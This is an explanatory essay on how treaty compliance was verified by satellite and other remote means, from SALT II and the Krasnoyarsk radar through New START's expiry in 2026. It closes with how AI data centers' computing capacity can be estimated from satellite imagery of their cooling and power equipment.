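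The Soviets encrypted some of the telemetry from their missile tests during the 1970s. The State Department judged in 1979 that this had not impeded verification of the Interim Agreement, which mainly limited launchers. SALT II also limited new types of missile, so it had to address encryption. It allowed each side to transmit telemetry by any method, including in code, but prohibited deliberate denial of telemetry whenever this impeded verification.

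The rule was awkward to enforce. To show that a coded signal impeded verification, the United States had to say which data it needed and could not get, and the Soviets could then work out which signals the Americans could read. Graybeal expected such talks to be among the most dangerous under SALT II and warned of a "slippery slope".

The dispute over the SS-X-25, a Soviet ICBM of the early 1980s, depended heavily on this data. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM, and the Soviets had already declared the SS-X-24 as theirs. They argued that the SS-X-25 was not a new type. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed from an existing missile's by more than 5%, or if it had different fuel or a different number of stages. For a missile that could carry 1,000 kg, a 5% difference in throw-weight is only 50 kg. The Soviets encoded more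 than 90% of the SS-X-25's test data, according to the Heritage Foundation.

In his January 1984 report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984), Reagan called the SS-X-25 a "probable" violation. He added that even if the missile was an old type, its warhead was too light under another SALT II rule, which required a single warhead to make up at least half the throw-weight. The evidence about the warhead came from the only test for which the Americans had data.

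Reagan was more definite about the encryption itself, which he called a violation. The United States had never ratified SALT II, so he described Soviet duties under it after 1981 as political commitments. In December 1985 the official Soviet news agency, Tass, dismissed his charges as an "anti-Soviet song and dance", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*. The dispute ended when Reagan abandoned SALT II in 1986. He cited encryption and the SS-25 among his reasons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

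### "Adequate" or "effective" verification

From 1984 the Reagan administration made its accusations public, in regular reports. Graybeal's successor, Robert Buchheim, had told the senators in 1979 that Soviet officials would tolerate even the word "cheating" in private but reacted badly to it in public. Everard finds in *Arms Control Discourse* that the administration played down the Commission's role during its first term. That may have made the Soviets less willing to compromise, though the disputes of the 1980s were also harder to settle than arguments over a net or a shelter.

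The Nixon and Carter administrations had asked for "adequate" verification. In a 1978 report to the Senate, the Carter administration conceded that the Soviets might get away with some cheating under SALT II. But it expected to discover in time to respond any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance. Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* made the same case to the public in 1979.

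The argument for this standard is that no monitoring system can find everything, and a treaty can be worth having even if the other side breaks it in small ways. Without a treaty, the United States would still have had to watch Soviet missiles, and doing so would have been harder because nothing would have prohibited concealment. Graybeal acknowledged that "adequate" was a matter of judgement. Someone who thought a few surviving American missiles would deter an attack could ignore many violations that would alarm someone who thought deterrence was fragile.

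Critics answered that small or unclear violations could be early signs of a large one. Perry argued in *Breakout Warning* (1977), a secret study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that the United States had to be able to recognise Soviet intentions as well as weapons. A new ICBM took four to eight years to develop and deploy, but he expected cruise missiles and mobile ICBMs to take less time and need less digging. He also worried that the United States had few spare satellites to use if one failed just when the Soviets were ready to deploy something. He concluded that national technical means might no longer be enough and that negotiators might have to ask for inspectors again.

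Reagan asked for "effective" verification. His 1984 report did not define the word, but it said that even militarily small violations mattered because each one made Americans suspect that there were others they had not found. In a letter of February 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), he said he would accept nothing less than "strict compliance with all provisions". This demand concerned Soviet conduct, whereas "adequate" had described what American intelligence needed to detect. A government can therefore make such a demand while admitting that it will miss some breaches.

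The critics were right that warning times were getting shorter. But Amrom Katz of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency unintentionally showed a problem with their standard when he said, in a remark Everard quotes, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This is a fair warning against complacency, but it would be equally true under any system of monitoring, including one with inspectors. It is more useful to ask whether a particular violation could stay hidden long enough to matter.

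Reagan's 1984 findings suggest that the strength of the evidence depended on the type of violation. He wrote that the Soviets had "probably" deployed a banned mobile missile, the SS-16, and were "likely" to have exceeded a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests, but he admitted that the evidence on both was ambiguous. He was more certain that a large radar building in Siberia was a violation.

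### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating*, the satellite was on a routine sweep and one building was already almost 150 m long and 90 m wide. The paper accused the administration of staying silent about the radar. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that they could not easily guide a defence of its interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland and faced north-east across Soviet territory.

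The Soviets answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which was one of the treaty's exceptions. Satellites could not verify the radar's purpose. The United States had relied on the same exceptions. When the Soviets questioned a new American radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, in 1975, the Americans replied that it was for early warning, space tracking and verification. But Shemya is at the western end of the Aleutian Islands, so the Americans had less need of the exceptions.

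In January 1984 Reagan reported that the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty, and in February 1985 he reported without qualification that it did. That year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*, American officials saw the radar as the most certain and most threatening Soviet violation of the past decade. Some critics thought the Soviets meant it to direct interceptors in battle.

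Both the Soviet explanation and the worst American suspicion were wrong. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, a CIA report of June 1986 identified the radar as an early-warning station, built to close the last gap in Soviet coverage. The Soviets had put it inland to save money and be near transport. The report remained secret until 2000. In December 1986 a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He also noted that his government had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for monitoring space.

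Both governments therefore had the right answer on file by the end of 1986, but the Soviets did not admit it for almost three more years. In the summer of 1988 Reagan's advisers considered six options, including declaring a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend or end a treaty. A memo in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* warned that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak, and that Congress might respond by passing a law to keep the United States within the ABM Treaty, which could restrict the administration's own missile-defence programme.

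At the treaty review that year, the Americans demanded that the Soviets dismantle the radar. According to a note published by the State Department, a Soviet official told them that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it, and informally suggested that the two countries run it together to track objects in deep space. The Americans refused. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, then offered to turn the site into a centre for international cooperation in space, which would also have saved the building.

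In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" of the treaty and compared its size to that of the Egyptian pyramids. He presented the admission as proof of a new policy of acknowledging and correcting mistakes (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). In February 1991 the American government was still sending Congress special reports on the radar's status.

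The radar was so large that it must have been under construction for many months, perhaps years, before American satellites detected it. The limits on radars were meant to give early warning of a wider defence, so any delay in finding one shortened that warning. The Soviets were also developing an ABM system whose individual sites would take only about half a year to build, although the State Department thought in 1979 that a nationwide defence would still take years.

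The warning came early enough for this radar, which never went into service. The United States had years to look for the interceptors and other radars that a nationwide defence would have needed. The same delay would have been too long for a weapon that could be ready within a year. Detection alone also did not make the Soviets correct the violation. They admitted it six years after the Americans photographed the site, and only once their own leaders had decided that the radar was not worth the dispute.

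## Where remote verification ran out, 1979–2026

Satellites were good at finding violations like the Krasnoyarsk radar, a huge building that could not move. By the late 1970s, however, much of the arms race had shifted to weapons that needed no large construction site.

Warheads were the hardest to count, because a crew could change the number under a nose cone without altering the silo. Mobile missiles were easy to photograph but hard to count, because 20 launchers seen in one forest on Monday and 20 in another on Thursday might be 40 launchers or the same 20. Cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets, combined both problems. The American Tomahawk was about 6 m long and fitted into a torpedo tube, and its nuclear and conventional versions looked the same from outside.

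### Counting missiles by type

When the SALT II talks began, negotiators had no agreed way to count MIRVed missiles. An American paper kept with the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still listed MIRV verification as unresolved. By the time Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, the two sides had agreed to count missiles by type (*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979, American Presidency Project).

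Under this rule, a missile counted as MIRVed if any missile of its type had ever flown a test with two or more independently targetable warheads, even if others of the type had flown with only one. If a launcher had held or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed. Each side could follow the other's flight tests and photograph its silos, so neither had to inspect individual missiles to apply the rule.

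The United States had 550 launchers for the Minuteman III, and all of them counted towards a limit of 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs. If it had taken two of the three warheads off 100 of these missiles, only 450 would still have been MIRVed, but all 550 launchers would still have counted, which is 22% too many. However, this way of counting meant that the Soviet Union needed to know only which type of missile each silo was for to verify the count.

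The error would have been much larger if negotiators had used tests to count warheads. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with as many as seven warheads but had never deployed it with more than three. Counting seven for each missile would have given 3,850 warheads, when the real number was at most 1,650. SALT II did not cap the total number of warheads, so this difference had no legal effect. But the treaty prohibited either side from putting more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested, and the United States separately promised not to test or deploy the Minuteman III with more than three.

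The drafters also anticipated some ways around the rule. A country could have practised releasing ten warheads by having a missile make ten aiming manoeuvres but drop only six, so the treaty counted manoeuvres whether or not the missile released anything. This method of counting applied only to missile tests, so it did not affect the film-dropping satellites that had complicated the 1969 idea of banning MIRV tests.

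Another problem was that silos for different missiles could look alike. Near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, the Soviet Union had SS-11 missiles without MIRVs in silos that resembled those of the MIRVed SS-19s nearby. The two sides agreed to count every ICBM launcher in both areas as MIRVed. Any launchers for MIRVed missiles that either side later built or rebuilt had to look different from the rest. SALT II also limited increases in a silo's volume to 32%, closing the gap in the 1972 rule that could have allowed about 52%.

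### Visible differences and an agreed database

Aircraft raised a similar difficulty, because a tanker and a bomber can share an airframe. SALT II let a state leave such an aircraft out of the count if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers built on a bomber airframe, and it agreed to add such features to them within six months of the treaty taking effect.

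Existing heavy bombers without long-range cruise missiles faced an easier test. They only had to look different from bombers that carried the missiles, and the difference did not have to affect what the aircraft could do. The US Air Force later gave its cruise-missile B-52Gs curved fairings at the wing roots, which satellites could photograph. Marking bombers this way helps verification if the owner is honest, but it cannot physically prevent an unmarked bomber from carrying the missiles.

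If a cruise missile had flown more than 600 km in a test, the treaty counted every missile of its type as long-range. A shorter-range version was exempt only if it looked different from the outside. The treaty applied the same rules to nuclear and conventional cruise missiles, which avoided the problem of telling them apart but also restricted conventional weapons.

SALT II dealt with mobile ICBMs mainly by postponing the question. A protocol banned their deployment until the end of 1981, after which the treaty's general limits would have applied to them. The Soviet Union also agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, a mobile ICBM, or to produce its third stage. The intermediate-range SS-20, which was permitted, consisted of the SS-16's first two stages, so a stock of third stages could have been used to convert SS-20s into SS-16s.

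The Soviet delegation had given no figures for its missile forces in 1972, but in 1979 both governments signed a database. That day the United States declared 1,054 ICBM launchers, 656 submarine launchers and 573 heavy bombers, a total of 2,283. The Soviet Union declared 1,398, 950 and 156, a total of 2,504. It would have had to remove 104 to meet the treaty's first limit of 2,400 and another 150 to meet the later limit of 2,250. The two sides were to report changes at every regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission.

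A declaration gave each side a specific figure to check against its photographs. Between November 1978 and June 1979, for example, the Soviet figure for launchers of MIRVed ICBMs rose from 576 to 608. American analysts could compare this increase of 32 with the silo conversions they had seen, and a large mismatch would have given them reason to ask about it.

The two governments never put all of these rules into practice. On 3 January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records.

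### Telemetry tapes and open garages

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 31 July 1991, was the first of these treaties to limit warheads directly. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* gives a ceiling of 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments agreed on how many warheads to count for each existing type of missile. For a new type, they would normally count the largest number it had carried in a test.

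A state could have tested a large new missile with one warhead and added more in a crisis. To guard against this, START set a minimum warhead count for each new type of missile, equal to 40% of its throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. For a new missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kg and a 110 kg warhead, the formula gives 480 ÷ 110, or about 4.4. The missile would count as carrying at least four warheads, even if it had flown with only one.

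By contrast, the counting rules understated what bombers could carry. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the United States could equip each for 20, so those aircraft counted as 1,500 warheads when their capacity might be 3,000. Negotiators were more lenient with bombers because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are less suited to a surprise attack. A counting rule provides certainty because both sides use the same number, but they may have political reasons to choose one that is too low.

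START's negotiators tried to make cruise missiles distinguishable as well. The treaty treated as nuclear every type of long-range air-launched cruise missile that had been tested from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988. A later type could be exempt if it was non-nuclear and looked different from the nuclear ones. The two governments left sea-launched cruise missiles out of the treaty and instead made political declarations that neither would deploy more than 880 long-range nuclear ones. Nobody had found an acceptable way to check how many of a ship's missiles were nuclear.

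Telemetry gave the two sides a way to check throw-weight, which Paul Nitze had asked about in 1969 without getting an answer. START limited the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 tonnes. It required a state to broadcast all the data measured during a missile test and banned encryption and jamming, except on up to 11 flights a year. After each test, the state also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and information to help the other side interpret them. American officials could now complain about missing signals without revealing which ones they could intercept.

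The two governments made mobile missiles countable by restricting where they could be based. Road-mobile launchers had to be based in areas of no more than 5 square kilometres, each with a maximum of ten launchers and no garage space for extra ones. They could leave for exercises and other permitted movements, but not indefinitely. Satellites could then search small, known areas instead of the forests of the Soviet Union.

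Either side could also ask the other to display its launchers. The host had up to 12 hours to open the garage roofs and move the launchers at least halfway outside, and had to leave them there until 18 hours after the request. This gave satellites at least six hours to photograph them. Each side could make seven requests a year, and one request could cover up to 10% of the road-mobile force at a single base. If a government used all seven on road-mobile launchers, it could check up to 70% of the force in a year.

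Displays were a much better check on declared launchers than on secret ones. An open roof could reveal an eleventh launcher in an area that was supposed to have ten, but not a launcher that the owner had never declared and kept in a warehouse elsewhere.

Inspectors helped close the gap left by remote verification. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, and START let inspectors check how many warheads a missile carried and watch the gates of factories that made mobile ICBMs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, national technical means still supplied most of the information, while inspections and data exchanges confirmed it.

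### The 1972 pledges in New START

The United States and Russia signed New START, the last treaty in this series, in April 2010. It allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads. Article X of the *New START Treaty* repeats almost word for word the 1972 promise not to interfere with the other side's national technical means. It also keeps the ban on concealment but omits the word "deliberate", which START had already dropped, so a complaining state no longer had to argue about intent.

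START and New START banned concealment at missile test ranges but allowed it at ICBM bases and permitted shelters against the weather. SALT II had protected satellite monitoring more by banning any silo shelter that impeded verification. START's open displays partly made up for the exceptions, but New START's articles had no equivalent and left the exchange of telemetry to mutual agreement. In *The New START Treaty*, the Congressional Research Service calls New START's monitoring system less costly and complex than START's.

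New START also stopped counting every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads. It counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, so a Minuteman III with one warhead counted as one. This made the missile count more accurate, but only because inspectors could visit a base and check a selected missile against its declared number. Bombers counted as one warhead each, whatever they could carry. Warheads in storage did not count, and the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that the treaty did not track warheads after they were removed from deployed launchers.

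Treaties had thus become less dependent on what satellites could see. SALT I had limited launchers because they were visible, but New START also limited warheads, which no satellite photograph could count. If inspections stopped, each government could still count the other's silos but would lose its direct check on the warheads.

### How the treaties ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, after President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001. Bush wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited, to protect against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. Monitoring had worked for three decades, and the United States did not accuse Russia of cheating, but the United States no longer wanted the limit. The pledge not to interfere with satellites survived in START and later in New START.

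Inspections under New START ended long before the treaty expired. The United States and Russia suspended them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. It said it would keep to the numerical limits but stopped supplying data, and the United States then withheld its own.

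For the next three years the United States had to judge Russian compliance largely from its own intelligence. The State Department told Congress that it could no longer determine whether Russia was keeping its deployed warheads below 1,550, although it did not think Russia had gone far above the limit. This period came closest to testing how well national technical means alone could verify a treaty designed around inspectors. They would probably have revealed a large build-up, but they could not confirm the warhead count.

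In September 2025, Russia proposed that both sides keep to New START's limits for a year after it expired. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked.

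The talks do not seem to have got far. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that Washington had declared itself free to act as it chose, though it was not yet speaking of a direct increase in its warheads. He added that the Americans had confirmed they were ready to return stored warheads to missiles and convert some aircraft back to nuclear use, according to Mamrov's report for Russian state television, *Гатилов* (2026). This is a Russian official's account, given to blame Washington for the treaty's end. In August a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue between the two countries. By late September the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that negotiations should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

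On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also set no timetable, and Putin said it had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

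China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in his published remarks, which was one possible sign of movement. But Trump said the same morning that China was asking whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, so China may only have changed the form of the condition.

### What satellites can establish now

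The end of New START left satellites working but removed the last promise between the United States and Russia not to interfere with those that monitor long-range missiles. Neither country has to declare its forces or keep its launchers at declared bases anymore. China never made such promises to either of them.

Analysts can still use satellite photographs to count Russia's silos and submarine missile tubes, and roughly count the bombers at its air bases. Mobile missiles are harder to count, but they need garages, maintenance and trained crews, so a large hidden force would be difficult to support without a visible base, though a few extra launchers could escape notice. In a chapter of *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* on monitoring without access to sites, Göttsche and Glaser (2021) conclude that future treaties could use satellites to confirm limits on launchers. They think satellites are unlikely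 to play the main part in confirming limits on warheads, which are small and can travel in ordinary-looking vehicles.

The possible error is large because both countries have missiles that carry fewer warheads than they could. When New START expired, the United States had about 400 Minuteman IIIs on alert with one warhead each. If it put three on half of them, it would add 400 warheads without building a new silo. Russia could do the same with several of its missiles. The work would take months, so intelligence agencies might notice the convoys or unusual activity at bases and storage sites, but a photograph of the finished silo would look the same as before.

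States no longer have a monopoly on satellite photographs. The first civilian Landsat satellite, launched in 1972, had a resolution of 80 m, too coarse to show a missile silo. In 1999 the commercial IKONOS satellite reached 1 m, and by 2021 a private customer could buy pictures at about 0.3 m, sharper than GAMBIT's in the late 1960s. Radar satellites could reach a similar resolution at night and through cloud. Other companies photographed the whole land surface every day at a resolution of a few metres, so an analyst could search the coarse daily pictures and then order a sharp one, much as the CIA had used CORONA to search and GAMBIT to look closely.

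Commercial satellite photographs revealed one of the largest nuclear construction projects since the Cold War. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, reported that pictures from the company Planet showed about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the desert of north-western China. A month later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, where they expected about 110 silos. A US Air Force research institute identified a smaller third field in Inner Mongolia that August. Later estimates put the total at about 320 silos.

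The builders had put inflatable domes over the silos. These hid the work underneath, as the American shelters of the 1970s had, but also made the sites easier to recognise. Eveleth knew such domes from a Chinese missile training area, and at the new fields they stood about 3 km apart in a regular grid. Digging near Yumen had begun in 2020, and outsiders found the field about a year later. The project needed several years, so this was early enough to detect it before it was finished.

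The discovery also gave the public evidence that did not require trusting an intelligence agency. American officials could discuss the silos without releasing secret photographs, which was one purpose of the open satellite NASA proposed in 1969.

But counting the silos did not show how many missiles China had. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had probably put missiles in more than 100 of them. START would have counted a silo as holding a missile no later than 12 months after digging began, so all 320 would have counted. If only 100 were full, that count would have been more than three times the real number. Under a treaty, China would have accepted the overstatement in return for limits on its rivals, or let inspectors confirm that some silos were empty. Without a treaty, foreign planners have to make their own assumptions, and cautious ones may assume that every silo is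 full.

Commercial images have other limits. Göttsche and Glaser consider nearly continuous surveillance of a site impractical even with many satellites, because optical cameras need daylight and clear skies and few countries can redirect a satellite at short notice. The commercial heat sensors available in 2021 had a resolution of about 100 m, so they could help show whether a large nuclear plant was operating but not what was happening in one small building. Governments can also restrict access, as the United States did in March 2025 when it temporarily cut Ukraine off from commercial images supplied through an American government programme. A country that relies on another's companies to check a treaty could therefore lose its evidence during a crisis.

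## What can be read from outside an AI data center, 2023–2026

A missile silo was easy to count because it took more than a year to build and then stayed where it was. An AI data center, a building or group of buildings full of specialised chips, has the same two features. To train a leading AI model, a company runs many thousands of these chips together for weeks or months. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so they need constant cooling. At most large sites, the machinery that removes the heat is outdoors, on the roof or beside the walls, where a satellite can photograph it.

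Computing capacity is harder to measure from outside than missile numbers were. A silo held at most one missile, so counting silos gave a number that a treaty could use directly. Data centers of the same size can differ widely in the number and speed of their chips, so an outside observer has to estimate the computing capacity from equipment such as cooling fans.

### National technical means for AI

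*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applied the arms control term "national technical means" to AI. The paper considered how to detect unauthorized data centers and prohibited training runs, such as those that exceed a limit on computation. Proposed limits usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

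The paper listed ten methods and used the term "national technical means" for the five that needed little or no access to the suspected country. Remote sensing and energy monitoring fit the older meaning of the term, but the five also include whistleblowers, customs records and financial data. Wasil and his co-authors considered infrared imaging particularly promising because chips give off heat that is hard to mask. They also suggested that states could promise not to interfere with the monitoring, as in START. The paper surveyed the methods but did not test any.

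Scher and Thiergart (2024) gave satellites a smaller role in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought an agreement would benefit from monitoring construction, but expected tracking the advanced chips from the factory onwards to be more reliable. Fewer than 20 factories make those chips, so monitors would have few places to watch. Searching for buildings would turn up many irrelevant ones, since more than 80% of the electricity that data centers used at the time went to ordinary computing. They also doubted that satellites could find small sites.

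*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, ranging from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff, each intended to be able to verify compliance by itself. Satellite and infrared images are a supplement to these layers that could help find hidden data centers, especially if inspectors could then visit the suspicious ones.

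Satellite surveillance nevertheless appears in six of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU*. They judge that satellites can reliably find a data center of more than about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones.

### From chips to megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10 MW powers roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Companies use many kinds of AI chip, so analysts convert each chip's capacity into an equivalent number of H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to the research group's public database of AI data centers, sets one H100-equivalent at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is the H100's theoretical peak for 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch believes most leading training runs use.

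At that speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents could do 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days. Chips in a real training run work well below their peak speed, and at a third of it the same job would take about 18 days, or about six months with 1,000 H100-equivalents. "AI compute" can mean either computing capacity, which depends on the chips, or the amount of calculation done, which also depends on how long they run. The equipment outside a building is direct evidence only of capacity.

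A data center's power needs can be estimated from the number of chips it holds. Scher and Thiergart, working partly from Nvidia's server specifications, put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. If that covers only the servers, 10,000 chips need 12 MW. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the "IT power" to about 13.7 MW. To account for cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply, Epoch multiplies this by the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT power. It normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, so the whole site would need about 16 to 19 MW.

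Ten megawatts is thus too low for 10,000 actual H100s, but it is closer to correct for newer chips, which do more calculation per watt. The table compares three American sites with a Chinese one. Epoch AI published the American figures in late 2026, and the Chinese figures come from its *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
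| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 8.1 MW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 8.4 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 12.7 MW |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 21 MW |

A megawatt at Abilene supports about 2.6 times as much AI compute as one at Horinger, and the difference is not visible in the cooling equipment. Performance per watt also improves over time, by about 1.6 times a year according to Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, chips that need 10 MW today could be replaced in three years by chips with the same performance that need about 2.4 MW.

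Compute per megawatt has risen slightly more slowly than that at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for compute every seven. These rates imply about 1.4 times as much compute per megawatt each year as the year before.

### Signs of a data center

Satellite photographs are most useful while a data center is going up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study by a trained imagery analyst, lists the stages to look for. Builders clear the site, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add a roof and outer walls, and then install cooling and electrical equipment. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images at 10 m resolution, sharp enough to show when builders cleared the land and added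 the roof.

Sharper satellite images taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of server racks will stand, and so give a rough idea of how many there will be. Satellites can't see inside after the roof is on, and the outside changes little once the building is finished.

According to the study, a data center usually takes 18 to 30 months to go from planning to service. The largest ones do not necessarily take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that big American sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1,000 MW, although the shortest time is a company's own projection. Search satellites pass often enough to photograph such a project many times.

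A finished data hall looks much like a warehouse because both are large buildings with flat roofs. If an analyst sees only trucks and loading bays around the edges, the building is probably a warehouse. A data center also has electrical and cooling equipment around it, which analysts can identify in images with a resolution of 50 cm or better.

Grid power reaches a data center through a substation, which usually looks like a grey slab with transformers and metal frames on it. The substation's size gives some idea of how much power the site can take. But builders in China and the United Arab Emirates often put substations indoors, and in any country a substation near a data hall may belong to somebody else.

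Most data centers also have diesel generators in case the grid fails. From above, they look like rows of long, pale boxes without fans, usually beside the main building. Companies often install enough to run the whole site at its peak, so multiplying the number of generators by the capacity of each gives another estimate of the site's power. The capacity normally comes from an air-pollution permit, because a photograph doesn't show it. This method is becoming less reliable because many of the largest sites now have much less backup power than they would need to run everything. Some sites also generate their main supply with gas turbines, which are bigger than the diesel generators and have exhaust stacks that look round from above.

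Cooling equipment is the most informative sign because its size depends on how much heat the computers produce. The two main types are cooling towers, which have a few large fans, often several metres across, and air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with many small fans. At Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that Oracle runs for OpenAI, each chiller has 24 fans. Counting fans that small requires imagery with a resolution of about 30 cm. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

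Thermal infrared cameras measure heat directly. The commercial sensors of 2021 had a resolution of about 100 m, but HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, can reach 3.5 m. At that resolution, a warm roof or a row of chillers would probably stand out from its surroundings, which could help show whether a finished building was in use. The Federation of American Scientists study leaves this to future research, so there is still little evidence from data centers to support Wasil's optimism about infrared. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out whether a site is running, but a drone has to fly over or near the site.

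Electricity use would be the closest measure of what a site is doing, but satellites cannot see it. Wasil and colleagues suggested obtaining grid data by espionage or installing devices to measure it. They thought an estimate of energy use could be converted into a rough number of FLOP, perhaps good enough to detect a large violation. Epoch AI says that data centers use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, so even if a meter accurately showed that a site averaged 70 MW, its capacity might be from 88 to 117 MW. A site with its own gas turbines might barely appear in the grid's records.

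### How Epoch AI gets from fans to chips

Epoch's researchers usually start from a news story, a company announcement or an earlier database, then use satellite pictures to find the exact site. When the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the county for large areas of newly cleared land. They found some big buildings and recognised them as Amazon's because they matched a site in Indiana. CIA interpreters had similarly narrowed their search for the first Soviet ICBMs by looking along railway lines. Epoch's researchers have also found sites by accident, coming across an Amazon data center and a Microsoft one while looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio.

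They then buy a sharp picture of the site or order a new one, identify the type of cooling, and count the units and fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. It uses features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. The next step is

*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*.

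The overhead is there because the cooling equipment also has to remove heat from power supplies and lights.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, a photograph shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Their total cooling capacity is 210.5 MW according to the model. A permit lists their maximum water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

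To turn IT power into chips, the researchers use

*number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)*.

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that sit alongside the AI chips, and the IT overhead covers the remaining computing equipment. The product of the two is about 1.74 for one recent Nvidia system, and Epoch applies this figure to other companies' servers too. With that overhead, a site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 57,000 chips that draw 1 kW each. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, that is equivalent to about 144,000 H100s.

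Only the 100 MW in this calculation comes from the photograph. Some companies announce which chips they have installed. For the other companies, Epoch estimates which chips the owner was buying at the time and assumes they went into service about three months after sale. A mistake here can be larger than any error in measuring the fans. If each chip in the example did the work of one H100, the building would have only 57,000 H100-equivalents.

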